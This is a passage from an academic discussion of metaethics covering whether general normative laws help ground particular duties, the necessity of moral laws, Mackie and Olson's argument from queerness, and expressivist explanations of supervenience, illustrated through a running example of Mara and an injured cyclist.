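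A bolder non-naturalist might question the principle that unexplained necessities count against a theory. Väyrynen mentions an argument by Wielenberg that the principle undermines itself. One could develop this worry by noting that whether something counts against a theory is itself a normative matter, because it is about what we have reason to believe. If such reasons are sui generis, the principle seems to describe another necessary connection between discontinuous properties, this time between what a theory implies and how much reason we have to believe it. A non-naturalist could then say that those who use the principle against her rely on the same sort of connection they object to. But this reply works only if reasons for belief are sui generis. A naturalist about those reasons can still use the principle, since he thinks that descriptive facts explain why some theories are less credible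 than others.

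## Do general laws help to make particular acts right or wrong?

Enoch thinks basic normative laws connect the cyclist's injury with Mara's duty. People often mention a general law when they explain a duty. If a child asks why Mara ought to stop, we might say that the cyclist is badly hurt and Mara can help. If the child asks why that matters, we might add that people ought to help anyone who is badly hurt when they easily can. Philosophers disagree about whether this general law helps to make it the case that Mara ought to stop, or only sums up many cases like hers.

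### With and without a law

Leaving Mara's promise aside, we can draw the two explanations like this:

- Full grounding: the cyclist is badly hurt + Mara can easily help → Mara ought to help
- Partial grounding: the cyclist is badly hurt + Mara can easily help + people ought to help anyone who is badly hurt when they easily can → Mara ought to help

A full ground is enough by itself to make something the case, while a partial ground does so only together with other facts. A ball's being red fully grounds its being coloured, but only partly grounds its being red and round.

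Many non-naturalists think they need the law, because if the injury and Mara's ability to help were enough to explain her duty, the duty might seem to be nothing over and above them. Van Doorn (2023) argues in *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths* that moral facts would then no longer seem to belong to a category of their own. But Leary introduced hybrid properties to show how descriptive facts could fully ground a duty that still belongs to a category of its own. Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, also distinguish explaining why an act is wrong from explaining what wrongness is. They point out that few people think an effect is nothing over and above its cause.

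Adding a law doesn't guarantee that duties are sui generis either. There is presumably a law that crimson things are red, and it holds because of what redness is. A naturalist can likewise say that the law about helping holds because of what a duty is. Leary raised a related problem. Perhaps there is a table in the room because particles are arranged in a certain way and a law connects such arrangements with tables. This explanation has the same structure as the explanation of Mara's duty, but nobody thinks that tables are sui generis. Fogal, in *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, replies that the laws differ in content, since only normative laws involve normative properties. That is true, but it doesn't explain what is special about those properties. So whether duties are sui generis depends less on whether a law helps to ground them than on whether the law follows from the nature of the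 things it connects.

### Never brute, but never fully explained

Väyrynen (2013), in *Grounding and Normative Explanation*, describes a tension between two things that most of us believe. One is that normative facts are never brute. If Mara ought to stop, something must make it so, and in the end this seems to be something descriptive. The other is that no normative fact has a complete explanation in purely descriptive terms. His argument for this, applied to Mara, is:

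1. Suppose the cyclist's injury explains why Mara ought to stop.
2. The injury can explain this only if, and because, it is normatively relevant, for example by being a reason to stop.
3. It is a normative fact that the injury is relevant in this way.
4. The injury can't explain its own relevance.
5. So the explanation is incomplete without a further normative fact.

The same reasoning applies to any other descriptive fact we might mention.

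Väyrynen objects that the injury may explain Mara's duty only if it is relevant, without its relevance being part of the explanation. Similarly, premises support a conclusion only if the argument is valid, but its validity isn't another premise. Even so, he thinks the argument he objects to has some force. Someone could accept every descriptive fact about the cyclist and still ask why Mara ought to stop. Repeating that the cyclist is bleeding wouldn't help, but saying that the bleeding is a reason to stop would at least be a start.

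A naturalist can answer that this person doesn't fully understand what a duty is, and that the injury would seem a complete explanation to anyone who did. Väyrynen thinks this answer fits best with the view that normative facts reduce to descriptive ones, so it is of little use to a non-naturalist.

Fogal and Risberg reduce the tension by distinguishing particular normative facts from general ones. It would be very strange if Mara ought to stop and nothing made it so, but much less strange if pain is bad and nothing further makes it bad. If only particular normative facts need an explanation, the injury and the law can together explain Mara's duty completely, while the most basic laws have no explanation. Fogal and Risberg seem right that particular facts need explanation most. But Väyrynen asks how we could recognise a normative fact that has no explanation, since failing to find an explanation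 after a long search may show only that we haven't looked hard enough.

### Are laws only summaries?

Berker doubts that laws help to ground anything. According to Fogal and Risberg, he thinks the best way to state a utilitarian law is that, necessarily, an action is required if and only if, and fully because, it maximises happiness. If that is true, the happiness an act produces is enough to explain why the act is required, and the law adds nothing to the explanation. We could restate the law so that an act is required because of the happiness it produces *together with this very law*. But then the statement of the law refers to the law itself, and the explanation seems circular.

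Berker concludes that moral laws are only summaries of which particular facts explain which others. We think about many generalisations this way. If every coin in a jar is silver, that is because this coin is silver, that coin is silver, and so on. The fact that this coin is silver partly explains the generalisation, so the generalisation can't also help to explain why this coin is silver.

Fogal and Risberg object that Berker's view makes supervenience mysterious. Suppose the injury fully explains Mara's duty, without any law. This explanation concerns only Mara and the cyclist, so it doesn't imply that an identical injury would give a duplicate of Mara a duty. If every possible person in the same situation has the same duty, Berker seems to have an enormous number of separate explanations that happen to match.

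Berker could appeal to a principle that Rosen calls Formality. Roughly, if one thing has a property because it has certain features, then anything with those features has the property for the same reason. Fogal and Risberg reply that Berker must treat Formality as another summary, so its truth would be just as surprising. A defender of Berker might instead accept Formality as a basic truth about grounding, which we need for colours as much as for duties. But a basic truth that determines what every case must be like is more than a summary, and accepting it gives up much of what made Berker's view distinctive.

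Fogal and Risberg think that a moral explanation has three parts: a particular descriptive fact, a general law, and the particular moral fact that the other two explain. They compare this with causation, where a law helps to explain an effect without being one of its causes. On their view, Berker's phrase "fully because" is ambiguous. The injury and Mara's ability to help may be all the *particular* facts that explain her duty, but the law still has to connect those facts to the duty.

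If the law isn't a summary, it needs a kind of generality that doesn't come from its instances. Fogal and Risberg express this with a symbol borrowed from Martin Glazier: "x is crimson << x is red" states that being crimson makes a thing red, whether or not anything is crimson. Berker is suspicious of a basic feature of reality that ordinary English can hardly express. Fogal and Risberg reply, following Rudolf Carnap, that ordinary language is like a pocket knife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. The reply is fair, but a new symbol doesn't explain how laws help to make acts right or wrong. Fogal and Risberg say that someone who holds this view may leave the notion of a law undefined.

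In *Robust Ethical Realism, Necessary Truths and the Miracle of Morality*, Vogelmann (2023) describes Enoch's comparison between moral laws and laws about alcohol. Two people of the same age in the same jurisdiction can't differ in whether they are old enough to buy a drink, because the law sets a minimum age. Someone explaining why a customer may buy a beer could mention only that she is twenty-five, but a fuller explanation would also mention the law.

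In reply to Berker, Enoch suggests that there is more than one kind of grounding. Someone could then say that the injury and Mara's ability fully ground her duty normatively, because they are everything that counts in favour of helping, but that they ground it metaphysically only together with a law. Fogal and Risberg are sceptical of multiplying kinds of grounding. Enoch's suggestion fits the way we answer questions about duties, but we would still need to know how the two kinds of grounding are related.

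### Does each law need another law?

Suppose the injury can't ground Mara's duty without a law to connect them. We can then ask what connects the injury and the law together to her duty. If the answer is a second law, saying that people ought to help when someone is hurt and the first law holds, we will need a third law to connect the injury and the first two laws to her duty, and so on without end.

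Lewis Carroll described a similar problem about reasoning in 1895. In his story, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still won't draw the conclusion, and asks Achilles to write down another premise. The usual moral is that we need rules for drawing conclusions, and that we can't use a rule to draw a conclusion if we treat it as one more premise.

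For this reason, Bader compares normative laws with rules of inference. Haderlie and Litland (2024), in *Grounding Legalism*, develop the comparison by denying that laws are facts. They ask us to imagine a machine that takes in some truths and produces the truths they ground. If we put in "it is raining", one part of the machine produces "it is raining or snowing". The machine needs that part to produce this truth, but the part isn't another truth we have to put in. They think that a law is similarly a relation that generates some truths from others. A utilitarian law would take in the truth that an act produces the most happiness and generate the truth that the act is required.

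This avoids Berker's choice between redundancy and circularity. The law isn't redundant, because the happiness wouldn't ground the requirement without it, and the explanation isn't circular, because the law doesn't have to mention itself. Haderlie and Litland agree with Berker that general moral *facts* do no grounding, but they think that the existence of a law grounds the further fact that the happiness grounds the requirement. Something then has to connect the law's existence with that further fact, which could restart the regress. They add a law about laws to make this connection, and it also covers its own cases, so they don't need a new law at every step.

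Haderlie and Litland's account also lets a non-naturalist accept that descriptive facts fully ground normative ones. It is part of the nature of "or" that "it is raining" grounds "it is raining or snowing". But if non-naturalists are right, it isn't part of the nature of being required that producing happiness makes an act required. So there is a gap between the happiness and the requirement, even though the happiness fully grounds it once the law exists. This is probably the best way to combine the two structures, but it depends on a notion of generating that Haderlie and Litland say they can't define.

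Moral Platonists, who think that wrongness belongs primarily to kinds of act, can stop the regress more simply. We can call a pen famous because that very pen belonged to Einstein, or because it is a pen of a famous kind. Similarly, Platonists think that for a particular act to be wrong is just for it to belong to a wrong kind, so they need no further moral law to connect the kind's wrongness with the act's. But they still have to say which kinds matter. As Fogal and Risberg note, if lying is wrong then lying on a Tuesday is presumably wrong too, but the day doesn't help explain why it is wrong.

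### Scanlon's pure principles

Scanlon uses general principles to explain supervenience. He distinguishes pure normative claims from mixed ones. The claim that Mara has a reason to stop is mixed, because it depends partly on whether there really is an injured cyclist in front of her. A pure claim says only that a fact of a certain sort *would* be a reason for someone in certain circumstances. In the notation introduced earlier, a pure principle has the form:

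∀x R(p, x, c, a)

Here "∀x" means "for every person x". Let p be that someone nearby is bleeding, c that x can easily help, and a the act of helping. The principle can be true even if nobody ever bleeds.

If pure principles hold in every possible world, supervenience follows. Whether Mara has a reason to stop depends on the pure principles and on descriptive facts, such as whether the cyclist is bleeding and whether Mara can help. The pure principles are the same for her double because they never vary, and the descriptive facts are the same because the two cases match, so nothing could give only one of them a reason. Fogal and Risberg defend the same strategy for moral laws in general, though they think that writing the principles as ordinary generalisations brings back the problem about the silver coins. Schroeder has suggested that Scanlon could leave out "for every person x", which would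 bring Scanlon's view close to Moral Platonism.

This explanation assumes that nobody has a reason unless some principle and some descriptive fact give it to her. Faraci asked Leary why that should be so, and a defender of principles has to answer him too. The explanation also assumes that the principles are metaphysically necessary, and McPherson would say that this only moves the unexplained necessity into the principles. Fogal and Risberg accept that a non-naturalist is left with an unexplained necessity. They suggest that basic moral principles resemble the truth that seven is prime, which holds independently of what happens in any possible world. By contrast, "it is raining or it isn't" is true in each world because of the weather there. They don't claim that this comparison makes the necessity less puzzling.

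### Laws that could have been different

Fine and Rosen avoid the puzzle by denying that the basic laws are metaphysically necessary. They think these laws are normatively necessary instead. On Rosen's definition, which Vogelmann quotes, a truth is normatively necessary if it holds and would still have held whatever the descriptive facts had been. The law about helping would have held even if Mara had been richer, nobody had believed in it, or the laws of physics had been different.

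It follows that a world could be exactly like ours descriptively but lack this law, so that Mara may walk on. No change in the descriptive facts would produce that world, since its descriptive facts are the same as ours. So the law can be normatively necessary even though a world without it is metaphysically possible. Strong supervenience is then false, but two people in *our* world still can't differ in their duties unless something descriptive differs too.

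Rosen thinks that non-naturalists should accept this, because strong supervenience would commit them to naturalism. In the last section but one, D\* was a predicate that joins the complete descriptions of all possible wrong acts with "or". With its help, we can put the argument, as Vogelmann presents it, in the following way:

1. Whatever is metaphysically necessary follows from the essences of things.
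2. If strong supervenience is true, it is metaphysically necessary that an act is wrong if and only if it is D\*.
3. So this follows from the essence of wrongness together with the essences of some other properties.
4. When a truth follows from several essences together, each essence makes its own separate contribution.
5. So the essence of wrongness must supply some condition for being wrong, and the essences of the other properties must ensure that this condition coincides with D\*.
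6. If those other properties are all descriptive, the condition is descriptive.
7. So wrongness has a descriptive definition, as naturalists believe.

An example illustrates the fourth step. You and Mara are essentially members of the same species. Neither of your essences includes anything about the other person, but being human is part of what you are and part of what she is, and together these facts imply that you belong to the same species.

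Vogelmann thinks the argument is strong but not conclusive. The sixth step fails if some of the other properties are normative, as Leary's hybrids are. Rosen replies that if the essences of all the normative properties together fix which acts are wrong, that is already a kind of naturalism. Vogelmann doesn't see why a non-naturalist must agree, although he admits that the distinction between naturalism and non-naturalism becomes less clear here. One could also reject the first step and hold that basic moral laws are necessary without following from anything's essence. Many non-naturalists seem to believe this, but they then need another account of what makes the laws necessary.

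Giving up strong supervenience would change moral thinking very little because, as Hattiangadi pointed out, we normally consider only worlds where our moral principles hold. Vogelmann compares this with asking whether a human could jump ten metres into the air. We say no because we consider only worlds where our laws of nature hold, not because those laws are metaphysically necessary.

The view does affect what can fully ground Mara's duty. If the cyclist has the same injury in both worlds and Mara has a duty in only one, we need the laws to explain the difference. Philosophers usually assume that a full ground guarantees what it grounds. On that assumption, the injury and Mara's ability to help can be only a partial ground. Fine instead thinks there is a special normative kind of grounding. It comes with normative necessity, but a ground of this kind doesn't guarantee what it grounds in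 worlds with other laws.

### Would it be an accident that people matter?

Vogelmann objects that if Rosen is right, it is a remarkable coincidence that people exist and also matter. There might never have been any people, and the normative laws might have given nobody a reason to protect human life or relieve suffering. Non-naturalists can't explain this coincidence by saying that the laws helped to produce us, because they think normative facts have no effects. Nor can they say that we made the laws favourable to ourselves, because they think the laws don't depend on our attitudes.

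He compares this with the belief that human beings suddenly appeared on Earth fully formed. Anyone who believed that should find it astonishing that the planet has the air, water and food we need. Evolution removes the coincidence by explaining how our needs came to fit our surroundings, but nothing similar could explain why the normative laws fit us. This problem differs from Street's, which was about why our normative *beliefs* match the normative truths. Enoch's reply to her doesn't help here, because even if our moral beliefs were perfectly reliable, it would still be luck that we matter.

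The comparison with Earth is not entirely convincing. Most planets would kill us at once, so it is surprising to find creatures like us on one that doesn't. But many kinds of things exist, and if the moral laws had made crystals valuable instead of people, what was valuable would still have matched what existed. Vogelmann can reply that people are a very specific kind of being, and that crystals are much more common. It is still unclear how unlikely the match is, because nobody knows how to assign probabilities to different moral laws.

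Sidgwick's thought that we can't accept arbitrary differences between right and wrong is a more direct objection to Rosen's view, since it doesn't depend on any coincidence. A non-naturalist who agrees with Sidgwick can go back to holding that the laws are metaphysically necessary, but then she has to accept a necessity that she can't explain.

### Can the laws stay in the background?

Van Doorn argues that non-naturalists use laws inconsistently. When asked about supervenience, they say that laws help to make particular acts right or wrong. Bedke and Hayward used the case of the oracle to object that Mara's concern for the cyclist shouldn't depend on what exists in a non-natural realm. In reply, some non-naturalists say instead that the cyclist's suffering alone makes it wrong to walk past, and that no non-natural fact is among the reasons why.

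On Van Doorn's account, a law that explains supervenience must be partly responsible for the particular moral facts, so that Mara would have no duty if the law didn't hold. It can't be a mere regularity, or a rule of thumb for working out what is right. Non-naturalists think that such a law is a sui generis fact about the world, so on their view a sui generis fact helps to make it wrong for Mara to walk past. Van Doorn adds that explaining why an act is wrong is closely connected with justifying the claim that one shouldn't do it, so the law must also play some part in the justification.

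Non-naturalists have a good reply to this last step. Väyrynen distinguishes the facts that *are* reasons from whatever explains why they are reasons. The cyclist's pain is a reason for Mara to stop. A follower of Kant might say that the categorical imperative explains why the pain is a reason, without being another reason. If Mara stopped for the sake of the categorical imperative rather than the cyclist, we might think she had missed the point. In the same way, a non-natural law could explain why the pain matters without being something Mara should care about. Richard Chappell similarly holds that non-natural properties only mark which natural features we should respond to.

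Van Doorn replies that if non-natural properties make it correct to care about happiness and not about counting blades of grass, they are still reasons at a higher level. He is right that non-naturalists who explain supervenience with laws can't say that the cyclist's pain alone explains Mara's reason to stop. But Bedke and Hayward's complaint was about what Mara should care about, and the law needn't be one of those things. Non-naturalists do have to accept the less comfortable claim that without the law, the cyclist's pain would give Mara no reason to stop. If the laws are metaphysically necessary, they can reply that the law couldn't have failed to hold. This reply isn't available on Rosen's view, because he thinks a world without the law is possible.

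## Might there be no normative facts at all?

If Rosen is right, there could have been a world descriptively just like ours in which the cyclist's pain gave Mara no reason to stop. Error theorists think our own world is like that. They agree with realists that when Mara judges that she ought to stop, she is trying to state a normative fact. But they think there are no such facts, so her judgement is mistaken. Expressivists also reject normative facts in the worldly sense, but they don't conclude that Mara is mistaken, because they don't think she was trying to describe anything.

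### The argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument for error theory, the argument from queerness, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). By "queer" he meant strange. He wrote that objective values, if they existed, would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*). His model was Plato's Form of the Good. He wrote that anyone acquainted with an objective good would pursue it, whatever she happened to want, as if it had "to-be-pursuedness" built into it (reproduced on the revision site Philosophy A Level). Properties such as height and shape have no such quality. Mackie also thought we would need an equally strange way of finding out about such values.

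Philosophers usually read Mackie as concluding that all moral judgements are mistaken. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind, so the argument people now draw from him may have a stronger conclusion than his own.

In a 2014 book, Jonas Olson tried to improve Mackie's argument from queerness. According to Morton and Sampson's *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness* (2014), he finds four possible sources of strangeness in Mackie's discussion and sets three aside. The first is supervenience, which is a problem only if distinct properties can't be necessarily connected, and Olson doesn't want error theory to depend on such a disputed principle. The second is our knowledge of moral facts. If we had no way of knowing about them, that would support scepticism, but the facts might still exist. The third is the supposed power of moral judgements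 to motivate us, which few non-naturalists think is as strong as the argument requires.

That leaves the relation of counting in favour. Olson has no quarrel with merely formal reasons, such as a chess player's reason not to move a rook diagonally, which anyone can escape by giving up chess or changing the rule. He also accepts reasons that consist in facts about what would satisfy someone's desires. But the cyclist's bleeding is supposed to count in favour of stopping whatever the rules are and whatever Mara wants. This is what Olson calls an irreducibly normative relation, and his argument is roughly:

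1. If there are moral facts, some facts count in favour of actions in an irreducibly normative way.
2. Irreducibly normative relations are queer.
3. So if there are moral facts, there are queer relations.
4. If moral facts require queer relations, moral facts are queer.
5. So moral facts are queer.

Olson then explains why people would believe in moral facts even if there were none. Natural selection favoured people who kept agreements, returned favours, looked after their relatives and punished those who broke important rules. Moral talk helps to enforce this behaviour, and it works better if people think the rules bind them whatever they want, because someone who thought morality was like chess could just stop playing. Since this explains our moral beliefs without any irreducibly normative relations, Olson concludes that we should not posit such relations.

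Naturalists can reject the first step. If Schroeder is right, for example, the bleeding counts in favour of stopping because stopping would promote something Mara wants, and Olson accepts facts of that kind. He has to say that such facts are not what people mean by moral reasons, which brings back the dispute over whether normative and natural facts are "just too different". His argument threatens non-naturalists more, because they accept the first step. They will want to know why it is a problem for a fact to be queer.

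### Three meanings of "queer"

"Queer" might mean non-natural, so that moral facts would be like ghosts. Non-naturalists can then easily accept the second step, but it gives them no reason to think that queer things don't exist. Only someone who already believes that everything is natural will draw that conclusion. The argument is still important for such a person, because if she comes to agree with Parfit that normative facts could not be natural, she should become an error theorist rather than a non-naturalist.

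Mackie's own phrase suggests that a queer thing is utterly unlike everything else. Everything differs from everything else in some way, so we need a test for *utter* difference. Morton and Sampson suggest imagining a world without the thing and then adding it. If this adds a new fundamental kind of thing to the world, the thing is queer. Irreducibly normative relations are probably queer by this test. But adding a stone to a world without physical objects also adds a new fundamental kind of thing, so by the same reasoning we shouldn't believe in stones. An error theorist could reply that it is strange for *normative* facts in particular to be fundamental, since they are supposed to depend on descriptive facts. That is a better objection, but it is a version of the puzzle about supervenience that Olson wanted to avoid.

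Error theorists will say that we need stones to explain what we see and feel, but we don't need moral facts to explain anything. Olson gives this kind of reply to the objection that neutrinos and aardvarks are queer too. Neutrinos and aardvarks may seem odd at first, but they are part of the best explanation of some of our observations. On this reading, calling moral facts queer means that believing in them is unparsimonious, because it adds a kind of thing to our theory without explaining anything more.

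This is the most promising reading, though it supports a weaker conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who value parsimony usually treat it as one consideration among many, so something else could outweigh it. Enoch, for instance, thinks we need irreducibly normative truths to deliberate, even if they explain nothing. The error theorist therefore has to reply to him before she can appeal to parsimony.

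It is also hard to show that a fact explains nothing. Suppose we call a fact irrelevant to an event if it makes the event no more likely, given the rest of the explanation. In Harman's case of the burning cat, wrongness is then irrelevant to your judgement, given what the youths did and the principles you hold. Morton and Sampson reply with an example in which a president presses a button, a missile hits Moscow, and Russia retaliates. Once we know that the missile has landed, learning who pressed the button may not make retaliation any more likely, but pressing it still helps to explain the retaliation. Perhaps wrongness also affects your judgement indirectly, by helping to explain how you came to have your principles. Cornell realists such as Boyd believe something like this, but most non-naturalists don't, so the reply is of little help to them.

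### Can "wrong" and "permissible" both be false?

Error theory can't be quite the view that all normative claims are false, though people often summarise it that way. "Either the sun is shining or Mara ought to stop" is true on a sunny day, whatever Mara ought to do. *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) gives two more examples, about a teacher who fails students for fun. If nothing is wrong, then it is true that failing them isn't wrong, and it may also be true that the teacher believes it is wrong.

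An error theorist can avoid these cases by limiting her claim to sentences that simply ascribe a normative property to something. She should also make an exception for trivial truths, such as that wrongful killing is wrong. But she still has to deal with these two:

- It is wrong for Mara to walk past.
- It is permissible for Mara to walk past.

If the first is false, the second seems to follow, so they can't both be false. Error theory then looks like a contradiction.

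Some error theorists, following Richard Joyce, say that "this act is wrong" and "this act is permissible" are neither true nor false. Both presuppose that there are moral facts, as "the king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. On another view, "permissible" doesn't name a property, and calling an act permissible only denies that it is wrong. The sentence about permissibility is then true without requiring any moral property to exist. Olson instead says that both sentences are false. He thinks "it isn't wrong" only suggests that the act is permissible, because we normally say this when we are applying some set of moral standards.

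The last two answers seem compatible if "permissible" has two meanings. Suppose nobody is playing chess and you slide a salt cellar across the table. You haven't broken any rule of chess, but you haven't made a legal move either. Similarly, an error theorist can say that walking past is permissible in one sense, because nothing forbids it, but not in another, because no authoritative standard allows it. This removes the contradiction, but the theory is no more comfortable, since it still implies that nothing forbids torturing the cyclist.

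### Are there reasons to believe error theory?

Olson's argument is about morality, but it is hard to keep it from applying to reasons for belief too. If the cyclist's bleeding can't irreducibly count in favour of stopping, then smoke presumably can't irreducibly count in favour of believing that there is a fire. An error theorist who accepts this has to agree with Streumer that there is no reason to believe anything, including error theory, so the theory seems self-defeating.

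But a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. The number of stars in the galaxy may be even, although nobody has any reason to think so. The objection therefore shows at most that there is something odd about defending error theory, not that the theory is false.

An error theorist can remove some of the oddness by using Olson's distinction between two kinds of reason. That smoke makes fire more likely is a fact about probability, not about what anyone ought to believe. She can also say that her theory meets standards for belief, such as believing what the evidence makes likely, just as she can say that a move is legal in chess. So she can claim that her premises are true and that her conclusion follows from them, without adding that anyone ought to accept it.

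The reply is coherent, but it requires us to give up the important judgment that someone who understands the evidence perfectly well and ignores it has done something worse than the visitor who broke the rhyming rule in Jacob's treehouse. Most of us share that judgment, but on this view she has broken a standard of belief in much the same way that the visitor broke the rule.

The reply also causes trouble for the argument from parsimony. Its conclusion is naturally put as the claim that we *shouldn't* believe in things we don't need. A thoroughgoing error theorist can't say this, or can't mean it in the authoritative sense. She could say instead that simpler theories are more likely to be true. But whether they are depends on how likely we should take them to be before we look at the evidence, and as Morton and Sampson note in discussing a related version of the argument, philosophers still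 disagree about whether there is one rational way to decide that. An error theorist also has to be careful about using the word "rational". So the objection doesn't refute error theory, but it does make the best argument for it harder to state.

### Blackburn's ban on mixed worlds

Expressivists treat normative judgements as plans or attitudes, so they don't have to say that everyone is making a vast mistake. Simon Blackburn argued that this view explains supervenience but realism doesn't.

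His argument is about what our concepts allow. We can state it with the three small worlds from earlier. In Alder both Mara and Nora ought to stop, in Birch both may walk on, and in Cedar only Mara ought to stop. Adapted to this case, the argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs from Blackburn's work is:

1. It is a conceptual truth that acts that match descriptively also match morally.
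2. No description of an act implies a moral verdict just by the meanings of the words. Utilitarianism may be true, but it isn't true by definition.
3. So our concepts allow a world like Alder and a world like Birch.
4. But they don't allow a world like Cedar.

Blackburn calls this last fact the ban on mixed worlds. To see why it is puzzling, suppose that nothing about a marble's shape implies what colour it is. We can then conceive of a bag in which all the round marbles are red and a bag in which they are all blue. It would be very strange if we couldn't also conceive of a bag with some of each. Realists think that "wrong" names a property, as "red" does. Blackburn thinks that if the meaning of "wrong" doesn't connect this property with any description of an act, we should be able to conceive of two matching acts, only one of which is wrong.

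A naturalist has a good answer, of a kind James Dreier suggested in 1992. Suppose you know that a code word, "blip", stands for some feature of a coin's shape, but you don't know which feature. For all you know, every perfectly round coin is blip, or none is. But you can be sure that two coins of exactly the same shape are either both blip or both not. If part of the meaning of "wrong" is that it stands for some natural property, our concepts rule out mixed worlds in the same way. Jackson can also reject the second step, since he thinks a sufficiently long description does imply a moral verdict.

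Non-naturalists can't use either answer. They could say, as Roberts does, that supervenience isn't a conceptual truth, in which case there is no ban to explain. Or they could say that people have simply chosen to use a concept that includes the ban, a reply the encyclopedia connects with Olson. That raises the question of why people chose that concept, which expressivists think they can answer.

### Why must our judgements match?

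Franzén's *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* quotes a passage in which R. M. Hare asks readers to imagine two pictures on a gallery wall, one an exact replica of the other. It makes sense to say that the pictures are exactly alike except that one has a signature, but not that they are exactly alike except that one is good. Hare explained this by considering how we teach people our standards. If we praised one picture and not its replica, a pupil would have no difference to notice.

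Blackburn's explanation appeals to decisions instead of teaching. Our moral attitudes are supposed to guide our choices, and they couldn't if we approved of an act one day and disapproved of an identical act the next.

Allan Gibbard developed the idea further in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). He thinks that judging that one ought to do something in a situation is, roughly, planning to do it in that situation. He imagines a planner with a "hyperplan", a complete plan that settles what to do in every situation anyone could face. A planner has to tell situations apart by their facts, so if two situations match in every factual respect, Gibbard says, "a plan can't distinguish them, permitting one and ruling out the other".

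Real people have far less complete plans. Suppose Mara is undecided about whether to tell a kind lie to a friend whose speech went badly, and a second situation matches hers in every factual detail. There seem to be four ways to fill in her plan: permit the lie in both situations, rule it out in both, permit it only in the first, or permit it only in the second. But no hyperplan contains either of the last two, so however Mara makes up her mind, she will reach the same verdict about both situations. Gibbard holds that a person is already committed to whatever is true of every hyperplan she could reach without changing her mind. So Mara is committed to treating the two lies alike, although she isn't yet committed to permitting them or to ruling them out.

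This explains the ban on mixed worlds. She hasn't finished planning, so both verdicts are still open to her, but no plan could include the mixture.

Nicholas Sturgeon doubted that planners have to treat identical situations alike. As Franzén puts the worry, even a perfect planner might like to act on a whim, doing one thing in one situation and something else in another just like it. Gibbard reasonably replies that a plan that permits you to act on a whim permits either act in both situations, so it still treats them alike. A plan that *required* different acts in the two situations would be useless, since you would have no way to tell which situation you were in.

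Sturgeon's more serious objection extends the complaint about teaching to every explanation that appeals to usefulness. Making decisions, like teaching, requires consistency only about cases fairly close to those we actually meet, and judging remote possible worlds inconsistently would do us no harm. Even if consistency about everything were useful, it wouldn't follow that anyone who was inconsistent had misunderstood the word "wrong".

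Gibbard can answer the part about remote worlds better than Hare or Blackburn can, because he appeals to what a plan is and not only to what makes plans useful. His critics can still ask why judging has to be like planning in this respect. We could imagine a creature who, for no reason, approves of one act and disapproves of its exact duplicate in another world. She would be very odd, but it is hard to find a contradiction in her attitudes.

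Franzén's newer explanation starts from taste. If you like the taste of a wine, you like a property that another glass may share exactly. So you can't like the taste of one glass and dislike the taste of the other if they taste the same. This also holds for wine in other possible worlds, because we judge it by our actual tastes. Similarly, most of us reject the claim that kicking dogs would be fine if nobody disapproved of it. When we imagine people who don't disapprove of it, we still disapprove of what they do. Franzén compares our attitudes to spectacles that we keep on whichever world we look at.

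Franzén's account has two advantages. It explains strong supervenience, whereas Hare and Blackburn tried to explain only the weak kind, which allows identical acts in different worlds to differ morally. It also applies to pictures, cocktails and hotel rooms, and few realists would want to treat "nice room" as a scientific term like "water". But not all attitudes are directed at properties. A widow may treasure her wedding ring and care nothing for a perfect copy. Franzén has to assume that moral approval is directed at properties, as enjoying a wine is. It very probably is, but this assumption is close to what his account was meant to explain.

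### Normative words inside "if" clauses

Expressivism says most about sentences like "It is wrong to walk past", which people do often use to express disapproval. The word "wrong" also appears in longer sentences, as in this argument:

1. If it is wrong to walk past, it is wrong to tell Nora to walk past.
2. It is wrong to walk past.
3. So it is wrong to tell Nora to walk past.

Someone who hasn't decided whether walking past is wrong can still accept the first premise. So the words "it is wrong to walk past" don't express disapproval within the "if" clause. But if they mean one thing in the first premise and another in the second, the argument equivocates and so is invalid. The argument is obviously valid, so expressivists need an account of "wrong" that covers both uses. Philosophers call this the embedding problem, or the Frege–Geach problem after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

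Gibbard's hyperplans also help here. Accepting the first premise means rejecting every complete plan that rules out walking past but permits telling Nora to do so, and accepting the second means rejecting every complete plan that permits walking past. Every remaining plan rules out telling Nora to walk past, so anyone who accepts both premises but permits telling Nora to walk past has no complete plan left.

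This works only if ruling out an act conflicts with permitting it. Believing that it is raining conflicts with believing that it isn't because the two beliefs can't both be true, but an expressivist can't begin by explaining a conflict between attitudes this way. Streumer (2025) reports in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that Schroeder thinks expressivists must explain why disapproving of an act is incompatible with tolerating it, while Derek Baker and Jack Woods think expressivists can take the incompatibility as basic. Taking it as basic is not absurd, since a person who both permits and rules out the same act clearly hasn't decided what to do.

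### Quasi-realism

Early expressivists said that there are no moral truths. Blackburn and Gibbard no longer say this. Blackburn's project, which he calls quasi-realism, starts from attitudes and tries to justify talking as realists do.

The first part of the project is minimalism about truth, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing to it. An expressivist who thinks Mara ought to stop can then also say that it is true that she ought to stop, that this is a fact in the thin sense, and that stopping has the property of being required.

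She also has to make sense of the idea that right and wrong don't depend on what we think. One example is the claim that kicking dogs would still be wrong if nobody thought so. A quasi-realist can treat this as a moral claim, which expresses disapproval of kicking dogs even in situations where nobody disapproves of it. Similarly, when Mara says she could be mistaken about what is wrong, she may be expressing approval of being willing to revise her attitudes when she learns more.

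It is less clear what quasi-realists can say about dependence. They want to deny that kicking dogs is wrong *because* we disapprove of it. The usual account treats this denial as another claim about what would be wrong if our attitudes were different. In *Quasi-Dependence* (2020), Berker objects that this account confuses what something depends on with what it varies with, but he thinks expressivists can find a better one.

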